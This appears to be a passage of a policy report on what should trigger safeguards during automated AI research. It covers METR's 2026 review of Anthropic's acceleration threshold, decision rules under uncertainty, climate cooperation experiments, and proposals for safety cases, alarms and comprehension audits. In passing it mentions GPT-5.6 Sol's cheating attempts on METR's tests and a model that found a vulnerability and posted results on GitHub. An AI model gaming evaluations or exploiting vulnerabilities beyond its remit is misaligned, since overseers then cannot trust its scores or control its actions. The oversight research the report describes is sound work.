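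Sensitivity may also vary along the scale. If a company has many tests for tasks of a few hours and almost none for tasks of a few weeks, r is high at the bottom and close to zero at the top, so the tests saturate. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near today's best estimate and tests for much more severe abilities. The first kind tracks steady progress, while the second limits how late the company can discover a crossing. They also find that competition between companies leads to worse tests, or stops people from acting on good ones.

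The model helps illustrate how the error behaves, but nobody knows the real value of r. Research ability also has more than one dimension, as the mixed results of the shadow evaluations showed. Because the model rules out overestimates, it does not cover false alarms.

### The best estimate or the upper bound

Test results usually come with a range of uncertainty, so a company has to decide whether to act when its best estimate reaches the trigger or earlier, when it can no longer rule out that the system has reached it.

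For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice between the best estimate and the upper bound can change the decision. Under METR's usual method, Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. In the example, a company using the best estimate would act at 17 hours, so it would do nothing yet. A company using the upper bound wouldn't need the error factor, because the interval already allows for error. Its threshold would be 160 / 2^(9/4), or about 34 hours, and Sol's upper bound of 40 exceeds that, so it would start building safeguards. The two rules disagree because the upper bound is 3.5 times the best estimate, and the fixed error factor allows for only a factor of two.

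Acting on the upper bound also gives a company a reason to improve its tests, since a narrower range lets it continue for longer without acting. A best-estimate rule gives no such reason. But the upper bound can become useless when tests fail badly. When METR discarded Sol's cheating attempts, the upper bound reached 11,400 hours, which is above any trigger anyone would choose and doesn't show how urgent the problem is.

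The choice comes down to the costs of being wrong. Call the cost of acting too early F, for a false alarm, and the cost of acting too late M, for a miss. If p is the probability that the system needs the safeguards, waiting has an expected cost of p × M and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Acting is better when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the company should act once there is a 50 per cent chance that the threshold has been crossed, which is roughly what using the best estimate does. Using the top of a 95 per cent interval means acting at about a 2.5 per cent chance, which makes sense if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that uses its best estimate is therefore implicitly treating a catastrophe as about as bad as an unnecessary delay.

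False alarms still matter because repeated testing makes them more likely. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the company tests every three months, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is about 34 per cent, assuming that the errors are independent. Staff who have experienced two needless delays may take the third warning less seriously or ask for a higher trigger.

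How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. If a company only starts to build safeguards, and capability continues to double every four months, an alarm that comes at half the right level is four months early. The company will need the safeguards soon anyway, so the money is wasted only if progress stops before the dangerous level. But if the company pauses unnecessarily, it can't recover the lost time. It would therefore make sense to use the upper bound to start preparing and the best estimate for more disruptive steps such as a pause, although a company that expected irreversible harm might want the upper bound for both.

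Anthropic's experience with biological risk supports acting early on safeguards. When it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied safeguards as a precaution, and it reports that the burden was reasonable. But it also found that this uncertainty was a weak argument for action by the rest of the industry. A company can protect its own models on the basis of a 2.5 per cent chance, but it is much harder to persuade rivals to slow down on that basis.

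### Uncertain thresholds and rival companies

A limit that one company observes may do little good if the others exceed it. Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy, where every country would benefit from keeping warming below a dangerous level but each would rather have the others pay for it. Barrett and Dannenberg ran laboratory games to see how people behave when they don't know exactly where the danger begins.

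*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes the first experiment, which involved 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player in the group €0.05. If the group didn't buy enough chips to reach a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges weren't binding.

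When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. When the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups pledged about 158 chips on average but bought 77. Only one of the ten bought enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and its chance was 7 per cent.

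The players' incentives explain the collapse. With a known threshold of 150, a player whose nine partners have bought 135 chips can prevent a €15 loss by buying the last 15 for €6. With a range of 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, worth €0.15 to the buyer. The buyer also gets €0.05 back for each chip, so a chip that costs €1 returns only €0.20. The whole group gains €2 from that chip, so everyone would be better off if all of them bought more, but no player gains by buying more alone.

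This reasoning predicts a point at which cooperation should fail. If the range of possible thresholds is R chips wide, a player gains by buying another expensive chip only when 15 / R + 0.05 is at least 1, so R can't be more than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with five ranges, all centred on 150, and ten groups for each:

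| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The paper reports 500 students, but its first and last rows match the results from 2012, so the two papers probably share those groups. Successful cooperation falls sharply between the second and third rows. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to end it, as the theory predicted.

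A good early warning might narrow the range of possible thresholds in time to act. Hurlstone's group first tested warnings that did not change the expected threshold. Reducing the uncertainty by 70 per cent had no effect, but reducing it by 90 per cent more than doubled the chance of avoiding disaster. A second experiment, reported by Hurlstone, White and Newell in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, added bad news to the warning. Its 750 participants played in groups of five, and halfway through the game some groups learned that the threshold was probably around 150 tokens, when they had been expecting about 100.

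Contributions rose sharply after the warning, but often not by enough. Only 28 per cent of groups reached 150 tokens after a moderately precise warning, and 36 per cent after a very precise one. Groups that had known from the beginning that the threshold was exactly 150 succeeded 64 per cent of the time. The late warning left little room to catch up, because a group that had given 60 tokens in the first half would need to give 90 of its remaining 100. A company that discovers halfway through its margin that progress has doubled in speed would be in a similar position.

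These results may also apply to AI companies. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't tell their players that the game was about the climate, and they expect the same behaviour wherever a group has to avoid a threshold in an unknown place, as with fish stocks, antibiotic resistance and debris in orbit. AI companies have a similar problem, since each loses by delaying while everyone shares the benefit. They also seem very uncertain about where the threshold is. In the 2012 game with the widest range of possible thresholds, players most often bought the ten cheap chips and none of the expensive ones. A company that pays for better monitoring but won't delay a model is making a similar choice, though there could be other reasons for it.

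In some ways the real situation is harder than the game. The chips all went into one total, so a generous player could partly make up for a mean one. Even so, both failures with a known threshold in 2012 happened because a single player gave much less than they had pledged. If one AI company loses control of a system, the restraint of the others may not help. Students who held back also gained only the money they saved, whereas a company that moves ahead while others wait may capture their customers.

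Other differences could make cooperation easier. There are only a few leading AI companies, they face the same choice repeatedly, and a government could check what they do. A larger loss could also help. If failure had cost each student €150 instead of €15, the theory would predict cooperation even with a range of about 158 chips, wider than any the experiments used. So company leaders who believe that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone have good reason to cooperate even if the threshold is very uncertain. Leaders who doubt this lack that reason. Uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't harm cooperation in the game, but this doesn't show that they would cooperate, because every loss was at least €10. The experiments never tested what happens when some players think that crossing the line might be harmless.

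An agreed trigger would not solve this by itself. Companies could all adopt a 17-hour line tomorrow and still be just as unsure where the danger began. In the game, people kept to a known threshold because missing it would certainly cost them €15. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest deliberately creating such a penalty where none exists naturally, and point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it.

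## What happened when Anthropic's acceleration threshold was tested in 2026?

Anthropic's acceleration threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automated research as a plausible cause. Until September 2026 the company maintained that it had not reached it. METR then published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, which put the pace at about twice its earlier level, and within about a week Anthropic declared the threshold met. The dispute was about the pace of progress. Nobody involved thought that Claude could replace Anthropic's researchers, which is the other way to meet the threshold, and the company's best model at the time of the August report was still far below its 85 per cent mark on CoBench.

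### The February survey

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from these models automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence behind this conclusion: internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. The public saw a summary of the survey but not the answers.

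In May METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because Anthropic had asked too few people, worded the questions badly and offered answer choices that were too coarse. A small sample leaves doubt even when everyone in it agrees. If a company asks 15 researchers whether a model could do their job and all 15 say no, as many as 18 per cent of the whole staff could still think that it could, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. With coarse answer choices, a researcher will answer no whether the model can do a tenth of her job or four-fifths of it. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no, which affects the result of a small survey more than that of a large one.

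METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. By May it also had the results of its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence because outsiders had been using the model for three months, but it would be very weak evidence about a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

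METR's most important objection turned out to be that Anthropic had overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. People surveyed about whether a model could replace them could all answer no even if they were working much faster than before. METR recommended surveying more people in more detail and using other measures that would show a change sooner.

### The public and private August reports

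In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

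METR, which read both versions, worked out a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's own early indicators. In its view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably assume 1.3 or 1.5, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

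METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible because METR treats the acceleration threshold as a warning, which should come while the risk is still low. METR also used a different standard of proof. Anthropic asked whether its best estimate had reached 2, while METR asked whether the evidence could rule out 2.

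Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends" and well below what the company's own researchers could do. It said METR's outside testing was consistent with this. METR later found that the trend itself had become much steeper in October 2025, so being in line with it was not reassuring. Testing one model could not have revealed this change, which was in how fast Anthropic moved from each model to the next.

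Later in September, Anthropic still held in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had not caused a sustained doubling. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in that card. That estimate doesn't exclude a doubling, so the denial was weaker than the public wording in August. The system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models, put the figure at about 1.7.

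### What METR did inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR also saw forecasts for future models and Anthropic's analyses of acceleration, and it calls its access unprecedented. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

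The main public evidence is scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

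Outsiders could not have done this calculation, because it includes models that Anthropic has never released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that with the public models alone, someone could still claim that Mythos was a single step up and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make that claim much harder to believe, and he says the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 because recent ones were added.

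METR based its overall conclusion on more than these scores. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR had not expected this result. It says that ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a marked acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong.

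### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But it doubts they explain why the faster pace has lasted.

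The interviews support this up to a point. One researcher told METR that people were finding promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas at once to see which worked. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR finds such answers hard to interpret, and developers in its own 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI was helping them at all. METR's interviewees said AI sped up research mostly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

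The acceleration began around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Rodriguez counts this in favour of METR's explanation, but the timing is weak evidence of AI's role in late 2025 if other causes contributed much of the acceleration then. The case for AI as the main cause depends more on the months since, and Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for the figure of 80 per cent.

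Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, offers a way to check whether these numbers are consistent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that better algorithms are only one source of progress. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement in a year. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates that algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

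If research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, labour has to be multiplied by the square of this speed-up, which is 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive, which she notes is surprisingly close to the 12 times they report.

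Agreement between a rough model and an informal poll is weak evidence, but it shows that a doubling does not require anything the staff would find absurd. If they have overestimated their productivity by a factor of two, the true figure would be 6, still within her range of 4 to 9. A sceptic could object that a tenfold uplift is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's index, on which Claude led only 26 per cent of the research work in August. People who closely direct or supervise most of the work do not obviously get ten times as much done. But the internal models that staff praised in the autumn are newer than that measurement, so the two figures may describe different stages.

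### Sceptical readings of the scores

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. Rodriguez adds that METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out particular models, and that nearly every version gave about 2. The lowest figures are therefore possible but not typical.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, so that part of the later rise was catching up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Catching up would weaken the claim that AI has doubled the pace more than the other explanation would, because a company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already found. Rodriguez reports that an economist, Karthik Tadepalli,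 tested part of this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but by different reasoning. He points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. If 5 of those points came from the one-off jump, the underlying rate is 14, or 1.4 times the old one.

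Whether to remove the jump depends partly on whether the years before October 2025 contained similar ones. Companies have always made some of their progress through larger training runs, and if there were earlier jumps, removing only the latest would bias the comparison. Ord's reading also implies that after Mythos, scores should have gone back to rising at about their old rate. The later internal models seem to count against that, since adding them raised the estimate, but three models in four months is a short series.

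Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, gives Ord a different reply. He says the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of its case that Anthropic left unredacted. This may well be true, but it makes the conclusion very hard to challenge, because a critic could refute all the public evidence without refuting METR's case.

### Why the verdict depends on the wording

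The estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, but its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is treated as roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is at least 2. A company that acts on its best estimate would do nothing yet, but one that weighs how bad each possible mistake would be would act if missing the threshold were more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

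The answer is less clear because Anthropic's policy has two baselines. Cotra uses the historical baseline and concludes that the threshold "has already been crossed". METR's judgement of about 2 supports her conclusion, and the condition about causes is easy to meet.

But the other baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect today without AI's help. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, it contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and other causes contribute 0.18. Counting only AI's share, progress is 1.72 times as fast as before. Without AI, it would be 1.18 times as fast, so AI has multiplied the pace by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. With these shares, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it. If the overall pace were exactly twice the old one and anything besides AI had contributed to the increase, AI would have less than doubled the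 pace by this measure.

METR's interviews and surveys, by contrast, suggest that using AI doubles the pace of capability progress, which would meet the second baseline directly. This could be right if progress without AI would have slowed by now because ideas have become harder to find. The 80 per cent is also only a guess about October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average over a year, so combining them gives a rough illustration at best.

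| How to read the threshold | Pace | At least 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores, best estimate | 1.9 | No |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | Yes, just |
| AI's share of the acceleration only | About 1.7 | No |
| Today's pace against today's pace without AI | About 1.6, or 2 going by interviews | Unclear |
| Scores from all developers | 1.4 | No |
| Upper end of the interval for Anthropic's scores | 2.8 | Yes |

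The historical baseline is also debatable. METR compared the past year with the average rate before October 2025, but Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest extended progress without significant AI help. If the fastest stretch was 20 per cent above that average, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. However, Anthropic's staff were already using Claude in 2025. If AI had raised the earlier average by 10 per cent, removing its effect would lower the baseline and raise the ratio from 1.9 to about 2.1. METR also notes that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would lead to an overestimate of the acceleration.

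The word "sustained", which Anthropic used to describe what had not yet happened, is also hard to apply. An average of 1.9 over twelve months could mean a steady pace of 1.9, or 1.5 for the first six months and 2.3 for the next six. In the second case, Anthropic would have been above 2 for half a year by October, and whether six months counts as sustained is a matter of opinion. METR saw some evidence that certain growth rates had risen further in recent months, which would make the second case more likely.

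METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, where a program can check the answer, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 on such tasks and 1.3 on everything else, and each counts for half of overall capabilities, the overall figure would be 1.6. METR is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. It also warns that AECI has sometimes understated how fast AI's real-world effects were growing. Rodriguez cites mathematics, where improvement in scores has not sped up much even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

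In October, Anthropic could have defended either answer based on what it had observed. But its policy also lets it count a doubling that it expects, and the evidence for that was stronger. METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Still, a company that is at 1.9, sees no obstacle ahead and uses better models for its research every few months has little reason to expect to stay below 2.

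### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so that readers know which kinds of evidence are missing.

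ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the response of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy as its responsible scaling officer. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the dangers METR worries about.

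The argument is serious. If a particular training method explains much of the acceleration, describing it would probably help rivals more than the public. The argument applies less well to evidence that would teach a rival little, such as a better survey of Anthropic's staff or an estimate of AI's contribution with the technical reasons left out. McCandlish's commercial and safety reasons also support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which of them was behind a particular one.

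METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, given the stakes. That judgement is worth taking seriously because METR took no money from Anthropic, reached a result that few of its staff seem to have expected, and disclosed its internal disagreements. Anthropic also had little reason to want this conclusion from a safety reviewer, and its own co-founder largely accepted it. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so another team with the same access might have settled on 1.5.

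### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic announced its change of position in documents for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* dates the public filing of the company's registration statement to 26 October and the first amendment to 2 November. According to the registration statement, as quoted by Cotra in the week of the amendment, Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The phrase could have been ordinary legal caution, since companies list many things that "may" happen when they describe risks to investors. Still, it was a clearer public warning than anything in the August report, published less than three months earlier.

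According to Rodriguez, a later filing stated that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because of both what the company expected from its next models and how fast it was already progressing. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do as a result.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 at about the same time and did not treat it as having met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, headed his discussion of this part of the system card "We Are Being Gaslit Here". His irritation is understandable, since the system card and the share filing give opposite impressions. Both can be true, though, because the filing was about the company's pace, which depends on unreleased models and on what Anthropic expects to build next, while a system card covers one model. Oddly, when the threshold is attached to single models, a company could double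 its pace through many small improvements without any one model qualifying.

In his response to METR, McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace, its position under the policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. Rodriguez wants those steps to include security that could stop the best-resourced hackers and monitoring of all of Anthropic's AI development, as the company has said it plans. Meeting the threshold makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted risk reports, though it does not by itself require a pause. Anthropic redacted so much in November that its next report on automated research may well need such a review.

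## What else could trigger safeguards, and who should decide?

The argument over whether Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 or 2 times its old pace mattered because the company had tied its duties to a single figure that nobody could measure precisely enough. Other triggers are much easier to observe, such as a date, the start of a training run, an unanswered alarm, or a researcher's failure to explain her own experiment. A rule based on one of these doesn't require finding the exact point where the danger begins. Someone still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and at present the company usually does.

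### Reviews at fixed points

The simplest alternative is to review a company's safeguards on a schedule, whatever the tests show. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that three early company policies included evaluations during training and before and after deployment. A scheduled review doesn't require proof that a model is dangerous, so a company can't postpone it by disputing a test score.

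The schedule can follow the calendar, as Anthropic's risk reports do, or the growth of effective compute. According to a forum post about OpenAI's first framework, *openai preparedness framework*, the company planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so it doubles about every 3.8 months. If progress were twice as fast, it would double every 1.9 months, and reviews would become more frequent to match. But to measure effective compute, the company's own staff have to estimate how much their algorithms have improved, and a low estimate delays the next review.

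Either kind of schedule can miss a change in how a company uses a model it already has. If managers let thousands of existing agents start training runs without approval, research could change completely before the next review. Requiring reviews for more kinds of events would help. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model, starts using one internally, or releases one.

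His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build its successors is also a kind of schedule. A government agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises Anthropic's own 14-day version because the company decides what counts as safety work and outsiders can't check whether it kept to the rule. Even a company acting in good faith would find it hard to separate safety work from other research. Training a model to remember its instructions over a long session, for example, makes it both safer and a better researcher. The proposed legal wait would apply only to a "much more capable" model, so somebody would have to define "much", and a company that made many small improvements might never have to wait.

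### A safety case before training continues

A scheduled review does not guarantee that anyone will act on what it finds. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a stricter condition, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. With a capability threshold, a company must act only once someone shows that a model may be dangerous. Under this proposal, the training team has to show that continuing is safe enough, so unresolved doubt counts against the run.

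Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat a safety case as an argument for deploying a system in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already said that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. A safety case for training is harder to make because the system changes during the run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that new abilities make it hard to write them as rigorously as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

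卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, sets out the details. The documentation should cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company isolates the model, and how it monitors what the model does. A colleague from outside the training team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company should immediately start a plan to pause every run that depends on it.

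Alarms are a faster trigger. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a similar rule from August, under which staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so an hour could pass before anyone has to stop the model. That is about as long as the model that posted its results on GitHub took to find the vulnerability it used. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, a considerable burden but a far smaller one than a long pause.

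As with OpenAI's earlier pause, a well-behaved model would never set off an alarm, however much of the research it did. A safety case could cover this if it had to explain how people would keep up with the research. A safety case's main weakness is that the people who write and approve it usually want to continue, and a well-written argument can still be wrong. Requiring a written dissent helps, but if a colleague writes it, that person also works for the company.

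OpenAI can reply that it has accepted real delays. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) cites the company's pause in training and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external release. The first review matters more here because it comes before the model starts helping with the company's everyday work.

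Twelve days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested extending this approach to the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds, with perplexity as the main measure alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree in advance how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

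These thresholds work as regular checkpoints, so none of them has to mark the start of danger. That makes an arbitrary number easier to defend, provided the checkpoints come often enough. Perplexity alone would not ensure frequent checkpoints, because it barely reflected the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. OpenAI gave no values for the thresholds and did not say who would enforce them.

### Testing whether people still understand the work

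A safety case is worth little if the people who sign it don't understand what the AI systems have built. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) argues for a trigger based on people's understanding, and quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published metrics of research automation, but neither has proposed values at which those metrics would trigger limits. The share of research work that Claude leads could rise from 26 to 60 per cent without triggering any rule.

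In a comprehension audit, outside experts choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it. If they choose the sparse attention project, the auditors study the code, the experiments and the records of decisions before telling the researcher, then meet her soon afterward, so she has little time to cram. For perhaps 90 minutes, they ask her why she dropped certain comparisons and kept others, how the code can fail, and how she interpreted the worse answers about long documents. It would not be enough to say that the agent tried something and the score went up. She may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer the questions.

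For each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process, at least one of the people responsible must be able to answer the auditors' questions well, though it need not be the same person each time. Nobody has to explain what the whole field doesn't know, such as why a neural network behaves as it does internally. The auditors are less demanding about results, and look only for familiarity and proper diligence. They judge what people understood when they approved the work, since learning it afterwards would defeat the purpose.

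The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team must stop developing the work, and the company must pause releases that depend on it, including internal ones, until the team fixes the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, the company must suspend that unit's authority to release anything and withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

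The company doesn't have to audit everything. If a share f of the research would fail and auditors pick n pieces at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With 17 audits a quarter, auditors have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure if 25 per cent of the work would fail, but only a 58 per cent chance if 5 per cent would. They would need 90 audits to have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure at the 5 per cent rate. Even if one of the 17 audits finds a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 29 per cent. Auditors could therefore check some work at random and some because it looks suspicious, but they would need to report the two sets of results separately.

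Bodkin and colleagues also studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64 per cent for code with detectable AI involvement and by 54 per cent for other code. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. Together, these figures roughly suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before but spread them over much more code, although the figures cover different groups. Comments fell for both kinds of code, so known AI authorship can't explain the whole decline, though some of the other code may also have come from AI. Public projects may differ from research inside the leading companies.

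Several objections concern the people in the meeting. Nervous researchers might do badly, companies might punish those who fail, and auditors who depend on a company for future access might be lenient. The proposal lets auditors allow for nerves, bars retaliation, and provides for oversight of the auditors. A deeper objection is that AI may eventually review AI's work better than people can. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown such review to be adequate, so people should stay responsible until a strong safety case does.

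The audits have an advantage over any fixed capability threshold because their limit moves with people's capacity to understand the work. If agents produce more than the staff can understand, more audits fail and the company has to slow down, but it can go faster if better tools help people follow more of the work. However, a team might be able to explain every change in a project and still produce a dangerous model. No one has tried these audits at a frontier company, and the pilot the paper proposes would not bind the company to restrict anything.

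### Moving resources instead of stopping

Stopping work is costly, so companies will look for reasons to avoid triggering a duty to stop. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy think tank, suggests a duty that would let most of a company's staff and computers keep working. Its proposal responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

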